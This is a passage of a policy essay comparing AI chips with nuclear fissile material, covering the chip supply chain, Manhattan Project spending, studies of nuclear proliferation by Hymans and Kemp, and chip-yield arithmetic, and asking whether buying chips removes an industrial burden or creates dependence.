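# AI chips compared with nuclear fuel: does buying the hardest input remove the industrial burden or turn it into dependence?

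## How nuclear fuel and AI chips are made, and how the two are compared

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs naturally in a form that a weapon could use, and neither is sold on an open market, so the states that sought nuclear weapons had to produce the material themselves. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on a physical input, the chips used to train and run AI models. The best known are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American company Nvidia. Both inputs are costly and hard to make, and writers on AI policy have often used the history of nuclear material as a guide to the politics of chips.

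An AI developer, however, orders its chips or rents time on chips that another company owns. A supply chain led by Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch machine-builder ASML makes the chips.

For a weapons programme, fissile material came with an industrial burden, meaning the work of organizing, staffing, building and running the plants that produce a critical input. In the American bomb project of the Second World War, those plants accounted for most of the spending. Whether an AI developer avoids this burden by buying chips depends on which part of the chip chain corresponds to which part of the nuclear one, and the people who draw the comparison disagree on that.

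### From uranium ore to fissile material

The nuclear fuel cycle runs from uranium mining through the making of reactor fuel to the handling of spent fuel. A mill near the mine concentrates the ore into a powder called yellowcake. Up to this point the work resembles other mining and ore processing. Yellowcake cannot be used in a weapon because natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, and less than one per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction.

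Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors need a few per cent, while weapons need far more, and international inspectors count anything from 20 per cent upwards as highly enriched. Uranium-235 is difficult to separate from uranium-238 because they are the same element and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A plant has to use the slight difference in their mass and repeat the separation a great many times. Its operator therefore needs many precise machines that work together without interruption, a dependable electricity supply and a permanent trained workforce.

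The other way to get fissile material is to make plutonium in a reactor. As the reactor operates, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium, which reprocessing then separates from the used fuel. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, they can be separated chemically, without the many repeated steps of enrichment. But used fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote equipment. The state also needs a reactor, fuel for it and people to run it before it has anything to reprocess.

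Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the steps where a civil industry can begin to produce weapons material. Both have peaceful uses, but an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel could in principle also make material for a bomb. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on enrichment capacity because it largely determines a state's "breakout time", the minimum time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. A state with a large enrichment plant may need only a political decision to start making that material, while one with just a mine and a stock of yellowcake is still a long way from a bomb.

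A country that wants only electricity can buy enriched fuel from abroad, as most countries with reactors do. Their electricity companies commonly pay a foreign firm to enrich uranium that they supply. The states that made their own fissile material were those that wanted it for weapons.

### From chip design to rented computing

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia designs its processors in-house but owns no factory that makes them. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), citing estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, put Nvidia's share of the AI computing power that chip firms shipped in the second quarter of 2026 at about three-fifths and Google's at about a quarter. Google designs its own processor, the TPU (tensor processing unit), with help from the American chip company Broadcom. Amazon also has its own line, Trainium, and uses outside design firms such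 as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI.

The size of Nvidia's lead depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s. The industry's total sales of computing power have taken about nine months to double, so the second-quarter figure probably understates Google's present share. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, counts chips instead. It expects shipments to rise from 15.8 million in 2026 to 26 million in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall to 33.1 per cent, partly because of new American export rules, according to UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*, a Taiwanese news report. This does not contradict the three-fifths figure, because it is a forecast and because counting chips gives a modest processor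 the same weight as Nvidia's most powerful one. By either measure, a handful of designers hold most of the market.

A factory makes a chip by printing its design, layer upon layer, onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells the machines that do it. ASML sells them to chip manufacturers, makes no AI chips itself, and has no dealings with most AI developers, so those developers depend on ASML indirectly, through the manufacturers.

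That company is usually TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips other firms have designed). TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put its share of the foundry market at 75 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung of South Korea at 6 per cent and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, at 5 per cent. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC's share at 72.5 per cent in the previous quarter. IDC (2026) expected only 44 per cent for the year, but its category also includes companies that make chips they design themselves. All three figures cover chips of every kind, including those for phones and cars, so they don't directly measure TSMC's share of production on the advanced processes that AI chips need.

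Running such a factory well takes more than money and machines. A foundry's costs depend on its yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, and engineers raise the yield by adjusting the process over a long time. Samsung has been making chips for decades, but its market share is still only a twelfth of TSMC's. According to Counterpoint Research, it has to improve the yield of its newest process to win orders for the most advanced chips. Of all the parts of the chip chain, the foundry is the most like an enrichment plant in how hard it is to organize. Both are very large, precise operations that have to run continuously and depend as much on the skill of the staff as on the equipment.

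A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips beside the processor, keeps it supplied. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the market, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). These shares can change quickly, as SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15 per cent a year earlier.

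Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. The leading method for AI chips is TSMC's CoWoS, so the company that makes the processor often also assembles the finished part. In March 2026 IDC reported that TSMC had raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. Even so, Counterpoint Research found that in the third quarter AI demand was still growing faster than the supply of either advanced chips or packaging. A customer with money may therefore still have to wait, and a shortage at any of these steps delays the finished chip.

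After packaging, contract manufacturers outside the semiconductor industry mount the chip in servers and fit the servers into racks. More firms do this work than the earlier steps, among them Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Celestica is the main outside assembler of Google's complete racks. UDN reported that Foxconn is expected to join it in the second half of 2027, with no more than a tenth of that year's work.

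The racks go into data centres, which supply them with power, cooling and network connections. The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese company Huawei runs a site in Inner Mongolia with its own chips, which has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record power capacity of a single site has doubled about every ten months since the middle of 2024, an indication of how much construction large chip purchases now involve.

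Epoch AI calculated from records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Several of the five are also cloud companies, which rent computing to customers over the internet, so an AI developer can train a model without taking delivery of a chip. The 71 per cent includes capacity that the owners keep for their own models, so the share of rented AI computing that each firm supplies may be quite different.

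The supply of nuclear equipment is less concentrated than the supply of AI chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states that coordinates rules on nuclear trade, keeps a list of goods with both civil and weapons uses. Each item on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to a 2019 count cited by Sastry and colleagues, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one. A state that wanted to make fissile material had great difficulty producing it, but could seek equipment from several suppliers. A buyer of advanced AI chips doesn't have to run a factory, but has almost no alternative if the few suppliers refuse to sell.

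### Whether the chip is the machine or the material

Sastry and colleagues develop their comparison in an appendix on uranium. In the main version of the comparison, miners turn ore into yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. On the AI side, factories turn materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that ends up below or above some level of capability. The chip corresponds to yellowcake, and training corresponds to enrichment.

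A footnote gives a different account, in which the chip is where the process happens and data is the material being processed. A single chip then resembles a single centrifuge, one of the spinning machines that each do a small part of an enrichment plant's work, and a data centre resembles the plant. This is a better comparison than the one between chips and yellowcake. Advanced chips are hard to make, as TSMC's position shows, and centrifuges also require demanding precision engineering, whereas yellowcake is among the easier products of the nuclear chain. In both versions, though, training corresponds to enrichment and takes place after the chips have arrived.

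Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare the chip to a different stage of the nuclear fuel chain. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", and they draw two parallels. Making chips, like enriching uranium, is complex and takes a lot of resources. And the computing power available to a developer, or compute, largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a weapon. For the second parallel, they cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. The correlation is a good reason to think compute is important, but it does not settle whether a chip is more like the fissile material or more like a machine that processes it.

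| Part of the AI chain | Sastry and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chip | Mining, which produces yellowcake | Enrichment |
| The chip | Yellowcake in the main version, a centrifuge in the footnote | Enriched uranium |
| The data centre | An enrichment plant | No counterpart |
| The training run | Enrichment | No counterpart |
| The trained model | Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | Sensitive weapons information |
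| What the numbers measure | Operations per watt, like the level of enrichment | Amount of compute, like the quantity of fissile material |

Both groups wanted to persuade governments that they could track chips as they track nuclear goods. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether chips are compared to centrifuges or to uranium, because governments monitor both. But the choice matters a great deal for judging the buyer's workload, which neither group set out to address.

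If an AI chip is like a centrifuge, buying chips covers the work of making the machines, but the buyer still has to build a plant and run them. Accounts of actual chip purchases fit this comparison well. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the price of the chips excludes the servers, networks and building, and a working data centre draws roughly twice the chips' combined maximum rated power. Chips may also sit unused for some time after delivery while the owner installs them.

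If the chip corresponds to enriched uranium, TSMC and its suppliers have done the hard work before delivery. The buyer's remaining work resembles that of the wartime weapon designers after the plants had sent them their material. The designers needed exceptional skill, but they did not need another industrial complex. On this reading, an AI developer with a large order from Nvidia starts close to the point that a weapons programme reached only after years of construction.

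The second reading also has a difficulty, which comes from the word "compute". The quantity of fissile material in a shipment is fixed when the shipment arrives, but the computation that trains a model depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. So if the amount of compute corresponds to the amount of fissile material, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, then part of that amount is produced in the buyer's own data centre, which somebody has to keep running.

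When an AI developer rents chips through the cloud, another company operates them. If chips are compared to centrifuges, the developer is in much the same position as an electricity company that sends its uranium away for enrichment, because another company's staff run the plant. Any account of the industrial burden a buyer has escaped therefore has to distinguish the company that trains the model from the company that operates the chips. Google does both, while a small firm that rents by the hour only trains the model.

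### Four answers

There are four views on what buying AI chips does to the industrial burden. The first is that the purchase removes it, because the chip factories have already done the work that a weapons programme had to organize for itself. The second is that the burden stays with whoever operates the chips, since a data centre is itself an industrial plant that needs power, staff and constant upkeep. The third is that the burden turns into dependence on a seller, or a seller's government, that can refuse a sale, delay it or attach conditions to it. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) took the American caps on chip exports of January 2025, which Washington later withdrew, as a sign that the United States is "willing and able to control AI compute access". The fourth is that the comparison misleads, because AI chips differ from fissile material in what they do and in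 how far their products can spread, so the nuclear record is a poor guide to what chip buyers have gained or lost.

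## Whether producing fissile material was the hardest organizational task

The claims that a chip buyer escapes an industrial burden, keeps it or trades it for dependence all assume that making fissile material was the hard part of a nuclear weapons programme. Specialists have generally thought so. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, called it the most difficult step in building a weapon. But a step can be difficult because it costs a lot, takes many people, often defeats the states that attempt it, or requires rare skills. The nuclear record is clear about cost and staffing, but much less clear about failure and skill.

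### What the Manhattan Project spent and whom it hired

The best support for the premise that producing fissile material was the hardest organizational task comes from the Manhattan Project. The Brookings Institution published a table of the project's estimated spending from 1942 through 1945, in dollars of the time.

| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 62.9% |
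| Hanford | 390 | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 3.9% |
| Research and development | 70 | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1.4% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium, and Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. Together they received about 84 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 per cent. Some of the Oak Ridge money went on a research laboratory, a headquarters and shared utilities, but its three enrichment plants cost about a billion dollars, or 53 per cent of the project's total.

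Those three plants used different methods. K-25 used gaseous diffusion, forcing uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster. Y-12 bent beams of electrically charged uranium in a magnetic field, and the much smaller S-50 relied on a temperature difference. The Americans built all three, and the plutonium reactors, during the war without knowing which would deliver enough material in time. Part of the cost therefore came from haste and uncertainty. A later state that knew which method worked could have produced the same material for less.

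Like the budget, the workforce was concentrated in producing fissile material. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives a peak of 125,310 contractor employees in June 1944, based on a once-secret personnel report. Less than two years earlier, the project had existed mostly on paper. Construction peaked early in 1944, and from then on most of the work was running the plants. Los Alamos and its associated sites had a couple of thousand people at most.

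Keeping workers was a large task. In an average month a fifth of the construction workforce at Hanford left, some through illness, some for other jobs and some because of the conditions. At that rate, managers had to replace the equivalent of the whole construction workforce every five months. Turnover among operators at Oak Ridge was lower, at 6.6 per cent a month. The project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the war ended in August 1945. The estimate assumes a uniform replacement rate of 17 per cent a month and counts anyone who left and came back as two people.

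If difficulty is measured in money and labour, these figures show that producing fissile material was the hardest task for the United States in the 1940s. They are weaker evidence about skill. A country with large engineering firms can expand a construction site quickly by spending more, but Los Alamos depended on a small group of physicists whom extra hiring at Oak Ridge could not have replaced. The American accounts also do not show whether the production plants would be the hardest part for a state with less industry, or for one that started thirty years later.

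### Seventeen projects and two kinds of state

The political scientist Jacques Hymans addressed that question in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). He counted seventeen "dedicated" weapons projects, meaning those whose top leadership had clearly committed to building a bomb. He timed each successful project from its start to its first test or, for Israel and Pakistan, to when they reportedly had usable weapons without testing. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) reviewed the book and printed Hymans's reply in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. The cases in Chase's list divide sharply by date.

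| Projects begun | Built a weapon | Ended without one | Unresolved in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1960s | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India | None | None |
| Since 1970 | South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea | Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq, Syria | Iran |

All seven of the early nuclear weapons projects succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. Six of the ten failed outright, or two thirds if we leave out Iran. Hymans points out in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that this is the opposite of what we should expect if technology were the main obstacle. The early projects had to discover how to make a bomb, while the later ones could read much of the science in published work and buy equipment on the black market.

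He first argues against two other explanations for the slowdown. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly all states accept inspections of their nuclear sites, but the inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, when the slowdown was already well under way. Lack of money was not the obstacle either, since the states that failed had on average been richer per head than those that succeeded.

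Hymans's own explanation is that scientists and engineers do this work well when the state gives them ample resources, lets them control their own work and wins their commitment to the goal, usually through national pride. Whether a state does so depends largely on its institutions. Borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, he contrasts "legal-rational" states, whose rules and professional offices make it hard for a ruler to interfere in technical decisions, with neopatrimonial states, where personal loyalty to the ruler matters more than rules. A neopatrimonial ruler can easily overrule an engineer, and his officials expect him to. The more he wants the bomb, the more likely he is to meddle. Legal-rational states ran most of the early projects, and neopatrimonial states ran most of the later ones.

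Maoist China looks like a counterexample, because it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, chose people for their expertise when the political culture favoured loyalty, and shielded them from Mao Zedong. Hymans thinks that if Nie had been merely competent, the Cultural Revolution would have disrupted the work before the bomb was ready. The Cultural Revolution sent scientists to pig farms and crippled China's nuclear submarine project.

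This evidence bears on the premise only indirectly, because Hymans measures how long a state took to get a bomb without separating the time spent making the material from the time spent designing the weapon. A country could appear among his failures because it never enriched any uranium, could not build a device, or had leaders who lost interest. To judge how hard it was to organize the production of fissile material, we have to examine the work within a project.

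### Iraq's enrichment effort

Iraq's project began after Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Saddam Hussein ordered a nuclear weapon. His scientists, angry at the attack, took up the task enthusiastically. They chose to enrich uranium electromagnetically, broadly the approach that had already worked at the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge.

In May 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took charge of the programme. According to *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Hibbs's 2013 review of Hymans's book, Kamel abruptly switched the programme from the electromagnetic method to gas centrifuges, relied on black-market suppliers to make up lost time and set scientists deadlines they could not meet. When the Gulf War ended in 1991, the centrifuges had not accumulated any enriched uranium. Iraq had spent about a billion dollars on the whole effort over roughly a decade and, Hymans writes,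 had produced only a tiny quantity of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched.

Iraq's case is quite favourable to the premise. The country had money, a ruler who wanted the bomb and a method the Americans had proved four decades earlier, but it failed at producing fissile material. Hymans attributes the failure to politics. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, an interview with Keck, he said that the scientists never felt secure in their posts, split into rival factions and cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it.

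Iraq's crash programme of 1990 is some evidence against the view that producing fissile material was the hardest task. Two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, Kamel started the programme to make a single bomb from a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had already supplied. Hymans reports that this effort, too, ran into technical problems and got almost nowhere. Because it had only months before the war, its failure doesn't show that the later steps were as hard as enrichment, but it does show that foreign-made material did not make a weapon easy for Iraq to build.

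Gaurav Kampani, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, read the Iraqi evidence differently. He argued that Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they still achieved little. He blamed the project's scientific leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who kept groups of researchers from sharing information and insisted on building the process around a Penning ionization gauge instead of using the proven American design. Iraq also lacked trained technicians and a strong industrial base. Kampani questioned whether neopatrimonial rule had ruined the nuclear project, since the same state succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons.

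This last objection to Hymans matters most here. Saddam was the ruler in all three programmes, so his habits alone can't account for the difference. The difference suggests that something about the nuclear task, or the enrichment step within it, demanded more of Iraq than missiles did. Hymans did not explain the missiles in his reply, though he welcomed Kampani's proposal to compare technologies as well as countries. He did address the earlier years, answering that Saddam had always controlled his scientists tightly and that Kamel's arrival made the control suffocating.

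Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, doubted the link between a country's institutions and its treatment of scientists. The Soviet Union was neopatrimonial when it built the bomb, yet its project was the second fastest. The United States had the fastest project, but it scored below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans used as a rough test. Fuhrmann also thought that Hymans had dismissed the leaders' determination too quickly as a cause. A world war drove the American project, and Brazil's may have faded because the country had less need for a bomb.

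Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies which exceptional people can overcome, and that institutions lie along a spectrum and can change. Mao's China, for instance, contained a faction that favoured rules and professional administration, and the nuclear project did best when that faction had more power. He accepted Kampani's summary that neopatrimonial rule is a necessary but insufficient condition for failure, and said this was what he had been trying to prove. South Korea is a difficult case even for that modest claim, because its project ended without a weapon and it isn't among the ten of the seventeen states that Fuhrmann lists as neopatrimonial on the index.

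The theory's weak point is measurement. India scores about the same as Yugoslavia on the index, but only India built a bomb. Hymans sets the score aside, citing country specialists who judge that India inherited a strong professional bureaucracy from British rule. He may well be right, but people weighing such qualitative evidence usually already know which projects succeeded, and Hymans concedes that others would find his procedure hard to replicate. With only seventeen cases, reclassifying two or three countries would weaken the pattern considerably.

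### How small an enrichment plant could become

Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has written a history of the gas centrifuge, approached the question by studying that machine. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a fast rotor, which pushes the heavier uranium-238 slightly further towards the wall. The Americans more or less abandoned the method during the war (Wellerstein, 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). By the 1960s engineers had made a basic version work, which changed the scale of the work needed to enrich uranium.

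*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of K-25, the wartime diffusion plant, with later centrifuge plants. K-25 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Two decades later, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as 20 million dollars. K-25 cost 5.8 billion in 1996 dollars, according to the Brookings table. The two costs aren't directly comparable because K-25 was built for a much larger output, but even allowing for that, the centrifuge plant was a far smaller organizational task.

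A February 1960 report to the State Department, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, warned that the centrifuge could put uranium-235 production within reach of 20 to 30 foreign countries.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. Earlier secret studies by the American and British governments supported this conclusion. Nextgov's *Expert*, a news report on the article, says Kemp found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, cites the same article in *Rethinking the Prevention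 of Nuclear Proliferation* but reports that thirteen of the twenty states built enrichment facilities without outside help. The two figures need not conflict, because a country can have outside help and still use few people.

Kemp defines success more narrowly than Hymans does. He counts a country once it has the centrifuge, whether or not it ever tries to make a bomb. Italy and Sweden developed the technology independently and never built weapons. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that most countries had stopped short, content to have the capability in case they needed it. His count therefore doesn't show how often a determined state would get from a first centrifuge to a bomb's worth of uranium. Scaling up from a working machine to a plant that runs without interruption is also an organizational task, and his figures for staff and cost describe what a plant would need more than what each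 of the fourteen countries built.

Kemp acknowledged that institutional weakness could still be an obstacle. "States must know how to run a research and development program," he told MIT News, and he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose political and bureaucratic habits had held them back. He and Hymans differ on how common this weakness is. Kemp expects it to stop a small subset of future proliferators, while Hymans considers it the usual condition of the states that have sought the bomb since 1970.

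In a later essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the Reed College political scientist Alexander Montgomery sides with Hymans on the general point while using some of Kemp's findings. Montgomery argues that a country can obtain a technology without managing to use it. Plans and machines come without tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. The buyer may also lack the engineers, materials and organization that the original designers took for granted.

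Kemp's main example is Pakistan. The engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, which had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. The rotor was difficult to build because it consisted of several tubes joined by flexible bellows and had to spin past the speed at which it begins to vibrate dangerously. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine, with a single-tube rotor that stays below that speed, but dropped it for Khan's. Kemp estimated that Pakistan took six years to complete the resulting design, while countries that developed the simple kind themselves took an average of two.

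Montgomery presents the delay as evidence that foreign technology can slow a programme down. It supports Kemp equally well, because his claim concerns the simple machine, which took two years. The Pakistani case also shows that a state may fail to choose the easy route even when it has one. Khan worked with little or no oversight, and the uranium programme competed with a rival plutonium programme. A well-run project might have compared the two designs and kept the cheaper one.

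Fuhrmann and Hymans had already disagreed about how much such help benefits nuclear projects. Hymans argued that badly managed projects gain far less from foreign assistance than well-managed ones and can even end up worse off. Fuhrmann thought it likely that Iraq, Iran, North Korea and others would have had a better chance if peaceful assistance had trained more of their people. Hymans cited a statistical study by Montgomery in support of his view. Their disagreement is relevant to purchased chips because it concerns how much a state gains by acquiring from others what it could not organize for itself.

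### The plutonium route

Almost everything Kemp measured, and most of what is known about Iraq, concerns enrichment. There is little evidence on plutonium. In the Manhattan Project, Hanford cost about a third as much as Oak Ridge, and Wellerstein's graphs show that Hanford needed far fewer people to operate. But the Hanford total covers the whole site, including the reactors, so it gives no separate cost for reprocessing.

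Until the centrifuge spread, many specialists thought plutonium was the easier route for a new nuclear state. Krass's *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation* (1983) reports that when gaseous diffusion was the only practical way to enrich uranium, specialists assumed only the richest industrial countries could afford a plant. They worried much more that a state would divert plutonium. North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuge technology it got from Khan did not speed its first bomb. According to Montgomery, states transferred sensitive nuclear technology, including reprocessing, enrichment and weapon designs, at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. That total does not show whether the reprocessing transfers were more successful than the others.

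Kemp's conclusion doesn't extend to the plutonium route. Nextgov reports that he still considered export controls useful against methods of making weapons material other than the centrifuge. If plutonium was the easier route, as people believed in the 1950s, the cost of Oak Ridge overstates what a state had to organize to get its first bomb. The $390 million spent on Hanford would then be a better measure, though it is still more than five times what the project spent at Los Alamos.

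### The task, the technology or the state

The American figures and Kemp's work together show that much of the wartime burden came from the technology of the period. Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 took far less work in 1964 than in 1944. But a capable state could also fail to master a technology. Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the United States worked on enriching uranium with lasers for 27 years and spent more than 2 billion dollars before a private company, which had taken over the programme, gave it up in 1999. The company wanted a process it could sell, however, and a weapons programme might have settled for an expensive one.

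Projects succeeded less often even as the centrifuge became easier to build, so technology alone can't explain Hymans's pattern. The quality of the state is a good candidate for another cause, even if his index measures it badly. Pakistan's choice of centrifuge suggests that the two causes interact, since a poorly governed project can pick a hard technology when an easy one is available. But the later states also differed from the earlier ones in how badly they wanted a bomb and how much industry they had, and seventeen cases are too few to separate these influences.

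The comparison with AI chips assumes that producing fissile material was the hardest organizational task, which is sound for the 1940s but doubtful for later decades. Production was by far the largest undertaking of the first weapons project. Once the basic centrifuge was available, a competent state could do it with a small staff, though competence was scarce. Buying the material instead of building a small centrifuge plant therefore saves a state much less organizational work than avoiding a plant like K-25. If the state can't manage engineers, the same weakness will probably appear in the work that remains. Any use of the nuclear record to show what a chip purchase saves has to specify the decade.

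Kemp's fourteen countries could be used to test Hymans's theory. Someone would have to score their institutions without knowing how their centrifuge projects turned out, then compare how long each country took to get the same simple machine running. If badly governed states were about as quick as well-governed ones, the quality of government would matter less than Hymans thinks, at least for enrichment. If they were much slower, or hardly appear among the fourteen, Kemp's claim about most developing countries would rest largely on evidence from better-governed states.

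Even then, it would be unclear whether enrichment was harder than the rest of the project. To find out, historians would need to divide the staff, money and years of each of Hymans's seventeen projects between making the material and turning it into a weapon, as the Brookings table allows for the United States. The secrecy of the later programmes makes such accounts hard to compile. Iraq's would be the most useful, because the same government tried to enrich uranium, tried to use uranium that others had enriched, and built missiles.

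## The view that buying chips removes the industrial burden

Buying an input saves more work when the input is harder to make. Fissile material took less work to produce once engineers had a simple centrifuge, but AI chips are taking more and more. This is the best argument for the view that buying chips removes the industrial burden. On this view, specialized suppliers have already done AI's equivalent of enrichment, so a developer that can pay for chips starts at a point that a weapons programme reached only after building enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge.

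Hendrycks and colleagues supply the main premise by comparing chipmaking to uranium enrichment. They use the comparison to argue for controls on chips and do not claim that buying chips ends the buyer's industrial work. The case for that claim rests mostly on what the suppliers do and how little of it an AI developer could reproduce.

### What suppliers do before delivery

ASML began its EUV programme in 1997. The next year it formed a research consortium with the German optics maker Zeiss and the light-source supplier Oxford Instruments, according to ASML's *Making EUV*. The company spent more than 6 billion euros on EUV research over 17 years and bought Cymer, a light-source specialist, to speed up the work, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. It shipped the first machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, 21 years after the programme began. By comparison, the seven early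 nuclear weapons projects that Hymans examined took about seven years on average.

ASML has over 44,000 staff and buys about 80 per cent of the materials and parts for its machines, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. It has 5,100 suppliers, but most of them probably make no parts, since in 2019 it had about 790 suppliers for its products and 4,200 for everything else. Its yearly research spending rose from 2.0 billion euros in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2025, so the work behind an EUV machine did not shrink after it reached the market.

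The foundry then has to use the machine well. To make one layer of a chip, its equipment lays a film on the wafer, adds a light-sensitive coating, prints the pattern, bakes and develops it, etches away the excess and strips off the coating. For some layers, it also bombards the wafer with ions. The foundry repeats this sequence for every layer, in a process that has hundreds of steps and can take six months.

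TSMC employed more than 90,000 people at the end of 2025, and its factories could process over 17 million wafers a year. The company reports that it spent 6.5 per cent of its revenue on research, about NT$246 billion (roughly US$8 billion). *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of its October earnings call, reports planned capital spending of US$60 to 64 billion for 2026. It had spent US$40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

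TSMC's 2026 budget, a record for the company, is roughly five times the cost of K-25, the largest plant at Oak Ridge, which cost about 12 billion in today's dollars. The company plans 13 new plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Divided among these plants, the 2026 budget comes to more than 3 billion dollars each. This is only a rough indication of what a plant costs, because construction and equipment take more than one year and some of the money goes to existing factories.

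TSMC and ASML together employ more people than the Manhattan Project's contractors did at their peak of about 125,000. Most of the two companies' employees don't work on AI chips, which made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to DIGITIMES. But a developer could not build just the part it needs, because the same research, equipment and experienced staff support all of TSMC's advanced production.

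Memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory, and its newest generation, HBM4, also has logic circuits in the base of the stack. Nvidia supplies the processor design and the software for programming it, including its CUDA platform and libraries of ready-made routines for AI mathematics. A developer that made its own processor would need to write or adapt similar software before its researchers could work at their usual speed.

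### Yield

The foundry's skill is easiest to see in its yield, the share of chips that work. A speck of dust or a badly printed line can ruin a chip. If such defects fall at random, a chip of area A on a wafer with D defects per unit of area has A × D defects on average. The probability that it has none is the yield:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The largest AI processors cover about 8 square centimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. In a factory with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, chips of this size average 0.8 defects each, and about 45 per cent of them work. In a factory with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, they average 4 defects each, and only about 2 per cent work. A standard 30-centimetre wafer has room for about sixty such chips, so the first factory gets about 27 working chips per wafer and the second gets about one. Both pay to process the whole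 wafer, so each working chip costs about 25 times as much in the second factory.

Small chips lose much less of their yield to defects. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre would have a yield of about 90 per cent in the first factory and 61 per cent in the second. A manufacturer can therefore run a reasonable business in small chips and still be unable to make large AI processors at a price customers would pay.

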